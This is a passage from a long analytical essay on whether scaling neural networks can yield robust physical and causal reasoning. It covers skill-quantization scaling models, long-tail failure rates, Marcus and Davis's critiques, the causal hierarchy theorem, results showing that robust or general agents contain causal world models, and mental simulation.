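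To check that this can happen, they built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or an even number of ones. Each subtask used its own three bits, so learning one did little to help a network with another. The most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly along the predicted curve.

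Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that predictions of some words improved suddenly at a particular size. For most words, though, predictions improved at several sizes. That could mean that most predictions draw on many skills, or that learning doesn't consist of discrete skills at all. Michaud and colleagues say that assuming discreteness everywhere was probably their riskiest step.

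*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the assumption that models learn discrete skills but questions the quantization model's account of how those skills accumulate. It reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls as training continues, and that an alternative "Domino" model seems closer to published results.

### The long tail

The main objection to Alexander's argument uses the same mathematics. Physical situations have a long tail, meaning that very many of them are individually rare but together common. Self-driving cars, for instance, keep encountering situations that their developers hadn't anticipated. Suppose that the k-th most common situation occurs with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and that a system has mastered the n most common situations and fails on all the others. Its failure rate is the sum of the remaining frequencies, which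 is roughly proportional to n^−a.

| Commonest situations mastered | Failures left if a = 1 | Failures left if a = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.8% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 0.8% |

To cut failures to a tenth, the system must master 10^(1/a) times as many situations, which is 10 times as many if a = 1 and 100 times as many if a = 0.5. The amount of data it needs grows even faster, because rarer situations appear less often in the data. If the system needs a fixed number of examples of each situation, as Michaud and colleagues assume in one version of their model, cutting failures to a tenth takes 100 times as much data at a = 1 and 1,000 times as much at a = 0.5.

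Everything therefore depends on a, and I know of no measurement of it for physical situations.

Michaud and colleagues' results for language models show how much the answer could vary. The way loss falls with model size implies that a is about 0.083, so a tenfold cut would take about a trillion times as many skills. When they grouped a small model's predictions by the skill each seemed to use, the group sizes implied a value of about 0.24, so the same cut would take about 15,000 times as many. They consider the two estimates compatible, given the uncertainty in their method. Neither is a forecast for robots, since loss on text doesn't measure how often a robot would fail in a kitchen.

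The calculation also limits what Alexander's third premise can support. He imagines an ideal test of human reasoning on which GPT-2 scores 20% and GPT-3, with about 100 times as many parameters, scores 40%, and he asks why some later model shouldn't score 100%. If failures follow a power law through those two scores, each further hundredfold increase removes only a quarter of the remaining failures. A model with 100 trillion parameters, which is his guess for the human brain and one he admits is irresponsible, would still fail 39% of the questions. If the scores instead follow an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it would fail about 26%. Neither curve has a point where progress must stop, so human-level reliability could be unaffordable even if the premise is true.

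There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. Developers also improve their data and training methods, so progress doesn't depend entirely on making models larger. And many uses don't require handling the rarest situations. If a = 1, a robot that has mastered the 10,000 most common situations fails about six times in 100,000, which is good enough for carrying coffee, though perhaps not for tasks where a failure could seriously injure someone.

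### Do learned skills overlap?

The best reply to the long-tail objection is that a system can learn the elements that situations share instead of learning each situation separately. Ten kinds of container, ten contents, ten floor surfaces and ten ways of walking make 10,000 situations, but a system that can handle new combinations of familiar elements, an ability known as composition, has only 40 elements to learn. Michaud and colleagues use an artificial task that leaves out this possibility because its subtasks have so little in common, but they acknowledge that real skills may depend on one another.

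Davis gives an example of how one idea can explain many cases. A child who helps with baking may learn that the thinner you roll the dough, the more cookies you get. The same child can soon see why books cover more of a table when they lie flat than when they are stacked, and why a can of paint goes on more thickly over a small area. All three follow from the fact that a fixed volume covers more area when it is thinner. Someone who understands this needs no separate rule for dough, books or paint, and can probably apply the same idea to plaster.

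Transfer of this kind isn't automatic in neural networks. Okawa and colleagues' image generators were slow to combine colours, shapes and sizes from their training pictures, and with some sets of pictures they never did.

The reply also brings Alexander closer to Marcus. For overlap to shorten the tail substantially, the system must learn rules as general as the one about volume and area. A system with enough such rules would have much of what Marcus says is missing. The two would then disagree mainly about whether ordinary training on special cases can produce those rules or researchers have to find another way to supply them.

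Experiments can test that disagreement. If a robot's skills overlap, it should need fewer demonstrations for each new kind of container. A robot that needed 400 demonstrations for its tenth kind of container and 20 for its hundredth would be good evidence for Alexander. If it still needed 400 for the hundredth, it would be handling the long tail one case at a time, much as Cyc's developers did.

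## The argument that a general solution is needed

Someone who thinks that AI needs a general solution would expect the robot to go on needing hundreds of demonstrations for each new kind of container. The case for this view runs through years of essays by Marcus and Davis, most of them about particular mistakes. Put in order, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyday physical situations combine in more ways than any training set can cover.
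2. Skills that a system has learned for particular cases don't combine to handle new ones.
3. Training a system on a case it got wrong fixes that case but leaves the cause of the failure in place.
4. A robust system therefore needs a mechanism that builds a model of each new situation.

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025), Marcus explains that a wandering ant keeps a running estimate of its position, so it can go straight home from a place it has never visited. He wants AI systems to track objects and events in a similar way, with stable representations that they update as things change. The ant's mechanism is general in that it works for any path, but it presumably doesn't help the ant judge whether a twig will bear its weight. A robot might likewise need several such mechanisms, which would put the truth somewhere between a single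 general solution and an accumulation of special cases.

### Combinations without limit

Marcus uses chess to show how quickly a game moves beyond memorised cases. After White's first move there are only 20 possible positions, but by the middle of the game there are billions. He reports that language models play the opening decently, because their training data contain many examples of it, but later get lost and make illegal moves.

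If a kitchen has twenty objects and each can be in any of ten places, there are 10^20 possible arrangements, and a robot that saw one per second would need about three trillion years to see them all. Most differences between these arrangements don't matter to a given task. The position of the salt, for example, has no effect on whether a cup spills. If only three of the twenty objects matter, a robot that ignores the rest has 1,000 arrangements to learn. The premise that there are too many situations to learn one by one is therefore true, but the difficulty is much smaller than the raw count suggests. However, knowing which three objects matter already takes a good deal of physical understanding.

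### Skills that don't combine

If a case-based skill is defined as one that works only in its own cases, such skills can't combine. The argument therefore depends on whether trained networks have skills of that kind.

Some AI systems apparently rely on special cases rather than a general understanding. Marcus asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, and it correctly explained that she can't. In an actual game that a reader sent him, ChatGPT tried that move. He also played noughts and crosses against Grok 3 with y's and z's in place of the usual symbols. He won in four moves, and Grok kept playing. Grok might have lost with the usual symbols too, so the new letters may not have been the problem. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that could navigate Manhattan using a patchwork of guesses about individual corners. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, its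 performance collapsed.

But Okawa and colleagues' image generators did learn to combine colours, shapes and sizes when trained on some sets of pictures. The premise therefore holds for only some networks, and a forecaster needs to know whether it holds for a particular system.

Marcus thinks it is clear from the design of language models that they lack a world model. One can find the representation of the board in a chess program, but nobody can point to the place in a language model that holds everything it knows about a given person. This shows that language models lack an explicit world model in Oh's sense. They could still have an implicit one that researchers haven't found. Marcus accepts one fairly solid example, a network for the board game Othello that seems to keep track of the board.

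### Fixing failures without fixing the cause

Marcus granted in 2022 that newer models gave more correct answers, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He thought they had absorbed more data about how people string words together but still lacked "cognitive models of the world", so he and Davis could still easily make them fail. Davis also noticed that Alexander had retried only the questions that the older models got wrong, and so couldn't tell whether the newer model now failed questions that the older ones had answered correctly. When Davis reran the full set, he found fewer absurd answers and some new successes, but also some new failures.

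Marcus then offered to bet that, if GPT-4 was just a bigger model of the same kind, he and Davis could find many failures in its physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting access. He would have been unlikely to lose, but a day is also long enough to find physics questions that most adults get wrong. We learn little from finding failures unless we also know how common they are and whether they share a cause.

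The premise assumes that the failures share a cause. If each failure comes from a separate gap in the system's knowledge, filling the gap removes the cause. Developers could find out which is true by testing similar cases. Suppose they train the robot on cups with holes until it reliably notices the holes, then hand it a torn bag of sugar. If it notices the tear, the training has taught it something about leaks in general. If it carries the bag anyway and spills the sugar, Marcus is right about that robot.

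The conclusion also goes slightly further than the premises. Sometimes one rule is enough without a model of the whole situation, as with the closed can of sand. A mechanism that selects and combines the right rules might be enough. Causal theorists have proved results about when a robust system must have learned a causal model, so this step doesn't have to rest on intuition.

### The first-step fallacy

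Even if scores keep rising, the improvement may not lead to the goal. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the assumption that it will the "first-step fallacy". Melanie Mitchell revived the term in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), quoting the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who described the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been inching along a continuum that ends in AI, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

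*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes an article in which Dreyfus wrote that AI showed a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". According to Mitchell, Dreyfus identified the unexpected obstacle as common sense.

The monkey comparison is persuasive because we know why climbing can't work. The tallest trees are a little over 100 metres high, and the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. Someone who kept a record of the monkeys' climbs would see steady progress until they ran out of taller trees, and she couldn't predict that limit from the record without also knowing how tall trees grow.

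The charge is therefore fair when the critic can say what the current method cannot provide. Dreyfus insisted on this in a letter to The New York Review of Books, which discussed a sceptic who wanted to end British funding for AI because past predictions had disappointed. Dreyfus replied that disappointing predictions were not enough, since a new program might soon overcome the old difficulty, and that his own book had given reasons to expect failures where they occurred.

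Without such a reason, the charge is too broad, because one can make it against the early stages of anything. A critic of weather forecasting could once have said that a good three-day forecast was no step towards a good six-day one, and would have been wrong. The charge also applies to general mechanisms. A researcher who builds a new kind of world model and shows that it works on a few coloured blocks has taken a first step too, and has no more right than Alexander to assume that the approach will extend to kitchens.

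Mitchell's own examples show how hard it is to judge at the time whether a system is a step towards general AI. She lists the chess computer Deep Blue and GPT-3 among the systems that people hailed as such steps. Deep Blue relied on exact rules, and physical tasks in a kitchen don't have them, so there was good reason to doubt that its methods would transfer. GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, later answered all of Marcus's old prompts correctly. This makes the comparison with the monkey less convincing than it was in 2021, though it doesn't show that GPT-3 was on the path to robust physical reasoning.

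### Patel's argument from how companies train their models

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses AI companies' spending as evidence for forecasting progress. Many companies now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach specific skills such as navigating a website or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that rehearsing these skills in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do almost any office job isn't close. He also quotes Beren Millidge, who takes the need for so much expert-written training material as a sign that models lack "the critical core of learning".

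Patel's best example comes from robotics. With very little practice, a person can operate today's robots by remote control and do useful work, so the hardware is good enough. Patel thinks a learner as good as a person would largely solve the problem. Because nobody has built one, developers have to go into a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry. This is strong evidence that something other than the hardware is missing, but weaker evidence about how much experience a learner needs, because the operator can reuse what she learned from decades of handling dishes.

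A biologist told Patel that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need its own training run. Kitchens also differ from one another, so a model trained for one would need another training run for the next.

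Training a skill in advance can make sense even for a good learner, which weakens the dilemma. Companies could teach a model to use a web browser once instead of having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but argues that most jobs also depend on many skills that are specific to one company or even one day.

Others have replied that a slow learner may be good enough. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* suggests that companies train skills this way because it works. This explains their behaviour, but the approach could still be missing something. A reader of Patel's post pointed out that an AI company can run tens of thousands of copies of a model, so even if each skill took 1,000 times as much data as a person needs, the copies could collect it faster than a person learns. That could work for laundry, which happens in every home. It would work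 less well for dangerous accidents, because it would be unsafe for thousands of robots to practise those in real kitchens.

The most direct reply came from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that the aim is to train on enough different tasks that the model starts to generalise, rather than to teach it every skill. He had seen this happen between GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, without having been trained to do so.

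If Amodei is right, a model trained on more tasks should need fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar one. The container test checks this, and it is a better guide than the size of the training budget, which both he and Patel can explain. The precedent may also be less helpful for robots, because developers still have to collect physical demonstrations home by home, whereas the web already contained text about almost everything.

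Language models train on trillions of tokens, while no person encounters trillions of words. Amodei agrees that this is a puzzle. He explains it by saying that people start with a great deal from evolution, while a language model starts with random numbers, so its training has to provide some of what evolution gave people as well as what people learn.

### What infants start with

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants start with a few general expectations about objects, which she calls core knowledge. They expect an object to hold together, to follow a continuous path without passing through other objects, and to affect another object only by touching it. These expectations resemble the principles that Davis and colleagues use to explain why coffee stays in a cup.

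The evidence comes largely from violation-of-expectation tests, in which experimenters compare how long a baby looks at a possible event and at a matched impossible one. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman put a box behind a screen that swung back like a drawbridge. Five-month-olds looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the box than when the box stopped it.

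If Spelke is right, people start with a small set of general principles and build everything else on them, which is roughly what Marcus thinks AI lacks. But a five-month-old has already spent well over a thousand hours looking at things, so this experiment alone can't show that the expectations are innate. Critics have also argued that babies in such experiments may be responding to simpler visual differences between the two events.

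Later evidence is more mixed. In 2001, Susan Hespos and Baillargeon reported that infants of about four and a half months notice something wrong when a tall object almost disappears behind a short screen, but don't notice the same problem with a short container until about seven and a half months. A baby with one general rule about height should pass both tests at the same age. Infants seem to start with some general principles and then learn the details one kind of event at a time, which partly supports both sides.

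A machine doesn't have to work the way a baby's mind does. The psychologist Steven Pinker writes that a model that fails at something people find easy may be missing a mechanism that people have. He adds that an artificial system can still equal or surpass a natural one while working differently, as aeroplanes do compared with birds.

### Generality as something a system has or lacks

Core knowledge is a starting point that could grow by degrees. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis makes the stronger claim that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, with nothing in between. Ruthenis uses this claim to explain a wider set of views and counts Yudkowsky among the people who hold them, but doesn't claim to speak for him.

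Ruthenis begins with analogies to computation and probability. A computing system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. If a system falls just short of this, there are some computations it can't do, however fast it is. And according to Ruthenis, anything that reasons correctly from limited information must follow the rules of probability.

Ruthenis then argues that the world is too big to fit inside any mind, so a mind has to summarise it. This is possible because the world comes in levels, each with its own simple rules. For example, one can predict a ball's motion without knowing anything about its particles. But nobody knows in advance what the rules at an unfamiliar level will be. Ruthenis concludes that a mind must be able to model anything, and that people can, apart from limits of memory and speed.

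Ruthenis thinks that language models can't create new procedures after training, although they look as if they can. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2. It has presumably never seen that word used as a variable, but it already has a procedure for sums with a gap for the variable. In Ruthenis's view, everything language models do works this way, with more and more abstract procedures. If so, scaling adds procedures without ever producing the ability to make them.

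The analogies to probabilistic reasoning and Turing-completeness are both weaker than they look. Exact probabilistic reasoning takes far too much computation in most real situations, so every reasoner has to approximate, and approximations can be better or worse by degrees. Universality may be all-or-nothing even though a system's practical abilities grow gradually. If a simple programmable calculator that can't repeat a step is given an instruction to jump back whenever a certain number isn't zero, it can in principle compute anything a supercomputer can, provided it has enough memory. Its owner will notice only that some programs are now shorter, and what she can do with it will still depend on its speed and memory, which improve gradually. An AI system could cross a similar line without anyone noticing, and present models may already have done so.

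Ruthenis accepts part of this. A newly formed core might have little computing power, and the rest of the system might rarely use it, just as people lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size. This makes the claim more plausible but harder to test, since a system with a weak core would behave much like one with no core. A defender could still say that progress should speed up, though not necessarily in a jump, once a system can build new concepts from its earlier ones.

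### Three claims that people often run together

Marcus, Patel and Ruthenis all think that today's models lack something important, but this doesn't imply that the missing part must use symbols or will arrive suddenly.

Marcus uses "symbols" to mean explicit variables, records and rules of the kind found in databases and chess programs. Marketplace (2025) reports that he wants people to program some of the rules of the world into AI systems. But in 2022 he thought it more likely that AI needed a new approach than that it needed symbols, and said he could be right about the need for a new approach but wrong about what it would be. He also noted that Yann LeCun, a leading neural-network researcher with whom he often clashes, agreed that scaling alone was unlikely to be enough. Several candidates for the missing mechanism don't use symbols.

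Even afterwards, people may disagree about whether anything new was needed. Marcus would count it as a new approach if a language model became one component of a larger system with a memory for storing and looking up statements. A model that writes notes to itself in a file and reads them later comes fairly close to this, though it isn't much of a new idea. He also expects that both camps would claim victory if a successful AI system turned out to be half language model and half something like Cyc.

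Patel and Ruthenis disagree about how sudden the change will be. Ruthenis expects a sharp jump once the general core takes over. Patel expects the ability to keep learning on the job to improve step by step, as the ability to learn from examples in a prompt has done. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that models could learn from such examples, and developers are still improving that ability. In December 2025, Patel predicted that some company would release a first version of on-the-job learning within a year, that its competitors would soon copy it, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

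## What causal theory proves

Marcus concludes that a robust system must build a model of each situation it meets. Causal theorists have proved something close to this, though only for simplified agents and under strong assumptions. They have also proved a limit on what any system can learn just by watching. To understand these results, we need a precise idea of a causal model.

### Three mechanisms behind the same videos

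In an invented example, a large set of short videos shows a cart and a box on a floor. For each video, someone records only whether the cart moved and whether the box moved. Both move in 45% of the videos, neither moves in 45%, only the cart moves in 5%, and only the box moves in 5%.

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, such as from the cart to the box it pushes. A structural causal model adds a rule that determines each variable's value from its causes in the graph and from hidden factors outside it. It also gives the probabilities of those factors. For example, the hidden factors might be whether the box is stuck to the floor and whether a string pulls it along whatever the cart does. Suppose the box is stuck in 10% of the videos and pulled by the string in another 10%. In the other 80%, it moves exactly when the cart does.

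The model can be used to answer questions at all three of Pearl's levels. One finds an association by running the rules unchanged and counting the results. One finds the effect of an intervention by replacing the rule for one variable with a fixed value and leaving the other rules alone. If someone forces the cart to move, the box moves too unless it is stuck, so it moves 90% of the time. But a model in which the box pushes the cart fits the videos equally well. In that model, forcing the cart to move would not affect the box, which would still move 50% of the time.

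A counterfactual takes more work because it concerns one particular video. Suppose that the cart and the box both moved, and we want to know whether the box would have moved if someone had held the cart still. The standard recipe has three steps:

1. Infer the hidden factors from what happened. The box moved, so it wasn't stuck. A free box was eight times as likely as a box on a string, so the chance of a string is now 1 in 9.
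2. Change the action. Replace the cart's rule with "stays still".
3. Predict again, keeping the hidden factors from the first step. A free box stays put and a box on a string moves, so the chance that the box would have moved anyway is 1 in 9, or about 11%.

Even perfect experiments can fail to determine this answer. Suppose instead that the box follows the cart in 90% of the videos, while in the other 10% a hidden device moves the box when the cart is still and holds it when the cart moves. The box then has a 90% chance of moving if we force the cart to move and a 10% chance if we hold the cart in place, exactly as with the string. But if both moved, the device wasn't active, so the box would certainly have stayed still if the cart had.

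| | Cart pushes box, which is sometimes stuck or on a string | Cart pushes box, but a device sometimes reverses the link | Box pushes cart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Videos in which cart and box agree | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that the box moves if someone forces the cart to move | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that the box would have moved without the cart, given that both moved | 11% | 0% | 100% |

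### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this kind of ambiguity is normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

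The exceptions all concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals. If the box always copies the cart, and experiments confirm it, no hidden factor can vary, so the experiments determine the counterfactuals. The step from observations to interventions has no exceptions, because for every model there is another that produces the same observations but different effects of interventions. Conversely, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that counterfactuals determine the effects of interventions, which in turn determine the observations.

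A missing correlation can mislead as much as a strong one. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, the recovery rate is 50% among both treated and untreated patients, so the data show no link between treatment and recovery. Yet treating everyone would raise the rate to 75%. The benefit doesn't appear in the data because the only patients who get the treatment are those whose outcome it can't change.

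More data of the same kind or more computing power won't close the gap. A video-predicting model that had seen only our notes on the cart and box could predict the next entry as well as anyone and still be wrong about what happens when someone pushes the cart. *World Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about current designs and concludes that they need more than scaling. Describing the world in coarser terms, such as objects instead of pixels, doesn't help either, because *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to simplified descriptions.

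### What the theorem leaves open

A system trained on recordings or text can still learn about causes, given suitable assumptions or data that contain more than passive observations. Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem isn't a general impossibility result.

Timing supplies one useful assumption. Our notes record only whether each object moved, but the videos themselves show which one moved first. If causes come before their effects, a box that starts moving after the cart can't have pushed it. (A person out of shot could still be pulling both with strings.)

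Many training sets also contain actions. A robot's recordings include its own movements, and text includes many reports of what people did and what happened next, from laboratory results to complaints that a chair broke when someone stood on it. A language model that learns to complete the sentence "When we forced the cart to move, the box moved nine times out of ten" has learned a fact about an intervention, even though it only observed the sentence. So the theorem can't show that language models lack causal knowledge. It does suggest that they will struggle where nobody has tried the experiment or written down the result, and no good assumption can substitute for that result.

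Recorded actions can mislead too. People in the earlier coffee example put lids on the fullest cups, which made lids look harmful. A robot that learns from human demonstrations can make the same mistake if the demonstrators acted on something its cameras didn't capture. Choosing some actions at random avoids this problem. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's levels, randomised trials are enough to estimate the effects of interventions, but estimating counterfactuals also requires knowing the underlying rules.

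The forum post *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* suggests that developers have been scaling the wrong thing, because a model that predicts a fixed body of text doesn't learn the consequences of its own actions. It suggests that training on continuing interaction with users and the world would restart progress. One commenter replied that learning by acting needs far more data than learning to predict.

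### Coping with changed surroundings

A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby is much weaker than its famous slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In the theorem, even a regulator that always does the same thing can count as a "model".

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a more meaningful version. Their agent makes one decision, and its score depends on both that decision and the state of its surroundings. They then change the surroundings by intervening on any variable, for instance fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount, or by choosing at random among several such changes. They tell the agent what the change is but don't let it practise afterwards. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who must judge their risks without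 first experimenting on them.

The agent's regret is the best possible average score minus its own. If the regret is zero after every such change, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph of everything that influences the score, along with all the probabilities. The intuition, from *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, is that to keep the score high, the agent must know how the score's direct causes affect it, then how their own causes affect them, and so on back up the graph.

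The proof extracts the causal model by finding the points at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing, before seeing anything, whether the box will move. We tell it that with probability p someone will force the cart to move and leave the box alone, and that otherwise someone will hold the box still. If the cart pushes the box, the chance that the box moves is 0.9p, so a perfect agent switches from "stays" to "moves" when p passes 56%. If the box pushes the cart, the chance is 0.5p, so "stays" is the better guess for any p below 100%. We can therefore tell which object pushes the other from the agent's guesses, without looking inside it or asking it about causes.

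An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, so its switching point gives only a range for the effect. If it switches at the same point as a perfect agent, but we know only that it loses at most 2 points per 100 guesses, we can infer that the effect of forcing the cart is between about 88% and 92%. If it may lose up to 10, the range widens to between about 81% and 99%. An agent that may lose up to 29 could make the same guesses whichever object pushes the other, so we could no longer tell the direction from this test.

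Richens and Everitt prove that this holds generally. For small regrets, the error in the extracted model grows in proportion to the regret, and the weakest causal links disappear first. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

### Reaching many goals

A robot can face new goals even if its surroundings never change. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in a world with finitely many states and fixed laws. The agent sees the state completely, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent must achieve every goal of depth up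 to n with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

Any such agent's behaviour contains a predictive model of its world. For example, an observer can find the chance that a push moves a box by offering a robot a choice between two goals. Both involve pushing the box 20 times, but the first is met if the box moves at most r times and the second if it moves more than r times. If each push works 90% of the time, a perfect robot chooses the second goal when r is small and switches to the first at around r = 18, so the observer can infer the 90% from where it switches.

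The theorem limits the error in the extracted probability P to √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 90%, this gives the following limits.

| How often the agent succeeds, compared with the best possible | Goals of depth 21 | Goals of depth 201 | Goals of depth 2,001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% as often | 10 points | 3.2 points | 1 point |
| 10% as often | 30 points | 9.5 points | 3 points |

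An agent that can reach long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it usually fails. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose one push in a thousand tips the box over. For the agent in the top row with goals of depth 201, the limit on the error is about 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the probability of tipping. That agent could behave as if boxes never tipped over. So the theorem allows an agent to be very capable overall and still ignorant of the rare situations that worry critics of Alexander's argument.

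An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need a model of the world. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal it must reach with its next action while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities of each action's outcomes. The agent only needs to know which action is best, not how likely it is to succeed. A system that answers one-step physics questions very well might therefore have learned much less than one that completes long tasks.

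Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the extracted models was still low, and it fell as the agents mastered longer goals. These results are encouraging, though a world with 20 states is much simpler than a real environment such as a kitchen.

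Reaching new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new surroundings. If two things always change within the same time step, an agent can plan perfectly in its usual surroundings without knowing which causes the other. Our robot might know exactly how often each of its actions makes the cart and the box move, and use that to pursue any goal. It would need to know which object pushes the other only if its surroundings changed, for example if someone bolted the cart to the floor.

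### Extensions and objections

Later papers relax several of these assumptions. Richens and Everitt assume that an agent's decision can't affect its surroundings, as when someone bets on an event, which excludes nearly everything a robot does. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a similar result for agents that change their surroundings, such as a robot that uses tools in a factory. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that can see only part of their world, a case Richens and colleagues had left open.

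*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces low worst-case regret with low average regret, which is much easier for a real system to achieve. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) shifts the question from how an agent behaves to what it must remember about its history.

A more basic objection concerns what it means to "contain" a model. In these theorems, an agent contains a model if an outsider could work one out from its behaviour. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can regard even a rule for choosing actions as containing a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. The theorems thus establish what Oh calls an implicit model, which may be weaker than the kind Marcus has in mind.

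The 2024 theorem also assumes extreme robustness. It covers agents that cope with every local change to every relevant variable, which no person can do. It implies that if a system lacks a causal model, some change will make it fail, but that change might never occur in a real kitchen. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, which seems to describe most people reasonably well.

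### What follows for the dispute

Marcus is right that a system can't be robust to enough changes without something equivalent to a causal model. But the theorems don't show that a system must acquire that model all at once, or that researchers need a new method to produce it. In the approximate versions of the theorems, the model becomes more accurate as performance improves, with no threshold at which an agent acquires one. This counts against Ruthenis's view that general intelligence is all or nothing, at least for this kind of knowledge.

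In principle, a system could satisfy the theorems with a huge table of special cases. Suppose a scene has 20 features, each either present or absent, and someone can leave each one alone, force it on, force it off or reverse it. There are 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations of changes. A table with the right response to each would contain the full causal model, but no robot could practise them all. If each feature depends directly on at most three others, however, a causal model needs at most 160 probabilities, which a system could learn a few at a time. The accumulation Alexander describes is therefore much more plausible if the system accumulates small causal rules that apply in many situations.

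The theorems don't establish whether ordinary training will find such rules. Richens and Everitt point out that training an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, since it can't do well without one. But they add that this incentive doesn't help if the training data fit several causal models equally well. For example, rewarding a system for predicting our notes on the cart and box wouldn't teach it which one pushes the other.

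## Candidates for a general mechanism

Ordinary training may not lead a system to the right causal model, so some researchers build in a particular way of modelling the world and let the system learn the details. The best-known proposals are step-by-step simulation, prediction of abstract representations, and generation of interactive video.

Each proposal applies one procedure to every situation, so it is a candidate for the general solution Marcus wants. But a single procedure can still need separate knowledge for each case. Cyc, for example, used logic throughout and needed about 30 million assertions.

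### Mental simulation

People can tell at a glance that a badly stacked tower of blocks will fall. In 2013, Battaglia and colleagues proposed that people do this with an "intuitive physics engine", a mental counterpart of the software that moves objects in video games.

The engine starts from an estimate of the scene, including each object's shape, position, weight and speed. It works out where everything will be a moment later, then repeats the calculation from there. Davis and Marcus, in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, illustrate this with a falling ball of height x and upward velocity v. At each time step Δ, the program computes

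x(t + Δ) = x(t) + Δ·v(t)
v(t + Δ) = v(t) − Δ·g

where g is the acceleration of gravity, and it stops when x reaches zero. The output is the ball's whole path. Because people see a scene only roughly, the intuitive engine is approximate and probabilistic. It might run ten times from slightly different starting positions, and if the tower falls in eight of the runs, the person concludes that it will probably fall.

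The same rules work for towers that nobody has built. One can also use them to predict the effect of an intervention, such as removing a block, by changing the starting scene and running the engine again.

Davis and Marcus describe twelve difficulties with using simulation for physical reasoning in AI. One is incomplete information. Someone going out to buy a dining table knows she won't be able to carry it home on a bicycle, even though she hasn't chosen a table yet and so has no particular shape to simulate. She could simulate a few typical tables and get the answer, but a simple rule about large, heavy objects gives it with much less effort.

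Another difficulty is the variety of materials. An ordinary household has perhaps a dozen kinds of cutting tool, and most people know what would happen if they tried to cut firewood with scissors. Davis and Marcus doubt that the physics or engineering literature contains good models of all this. Even a string with a weight on it may tangle, knot, twist or snap. When they wrote, few if any physics engines covered more than taut and loose strings, and perhaps snapping. Somebody also has to choose which simplified model suits the problem, and Davis and Marcus knew of no algorithm that does this efficiently for arbitrary problems.

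Some inferences need no simulation, such as the conclusion that sand stays in a closed can. In other cases, different information is more useful than simulation. To predict where a baseball will go, it helps more to know how accurate the pitcher is than to simulate the throw from what one can see.

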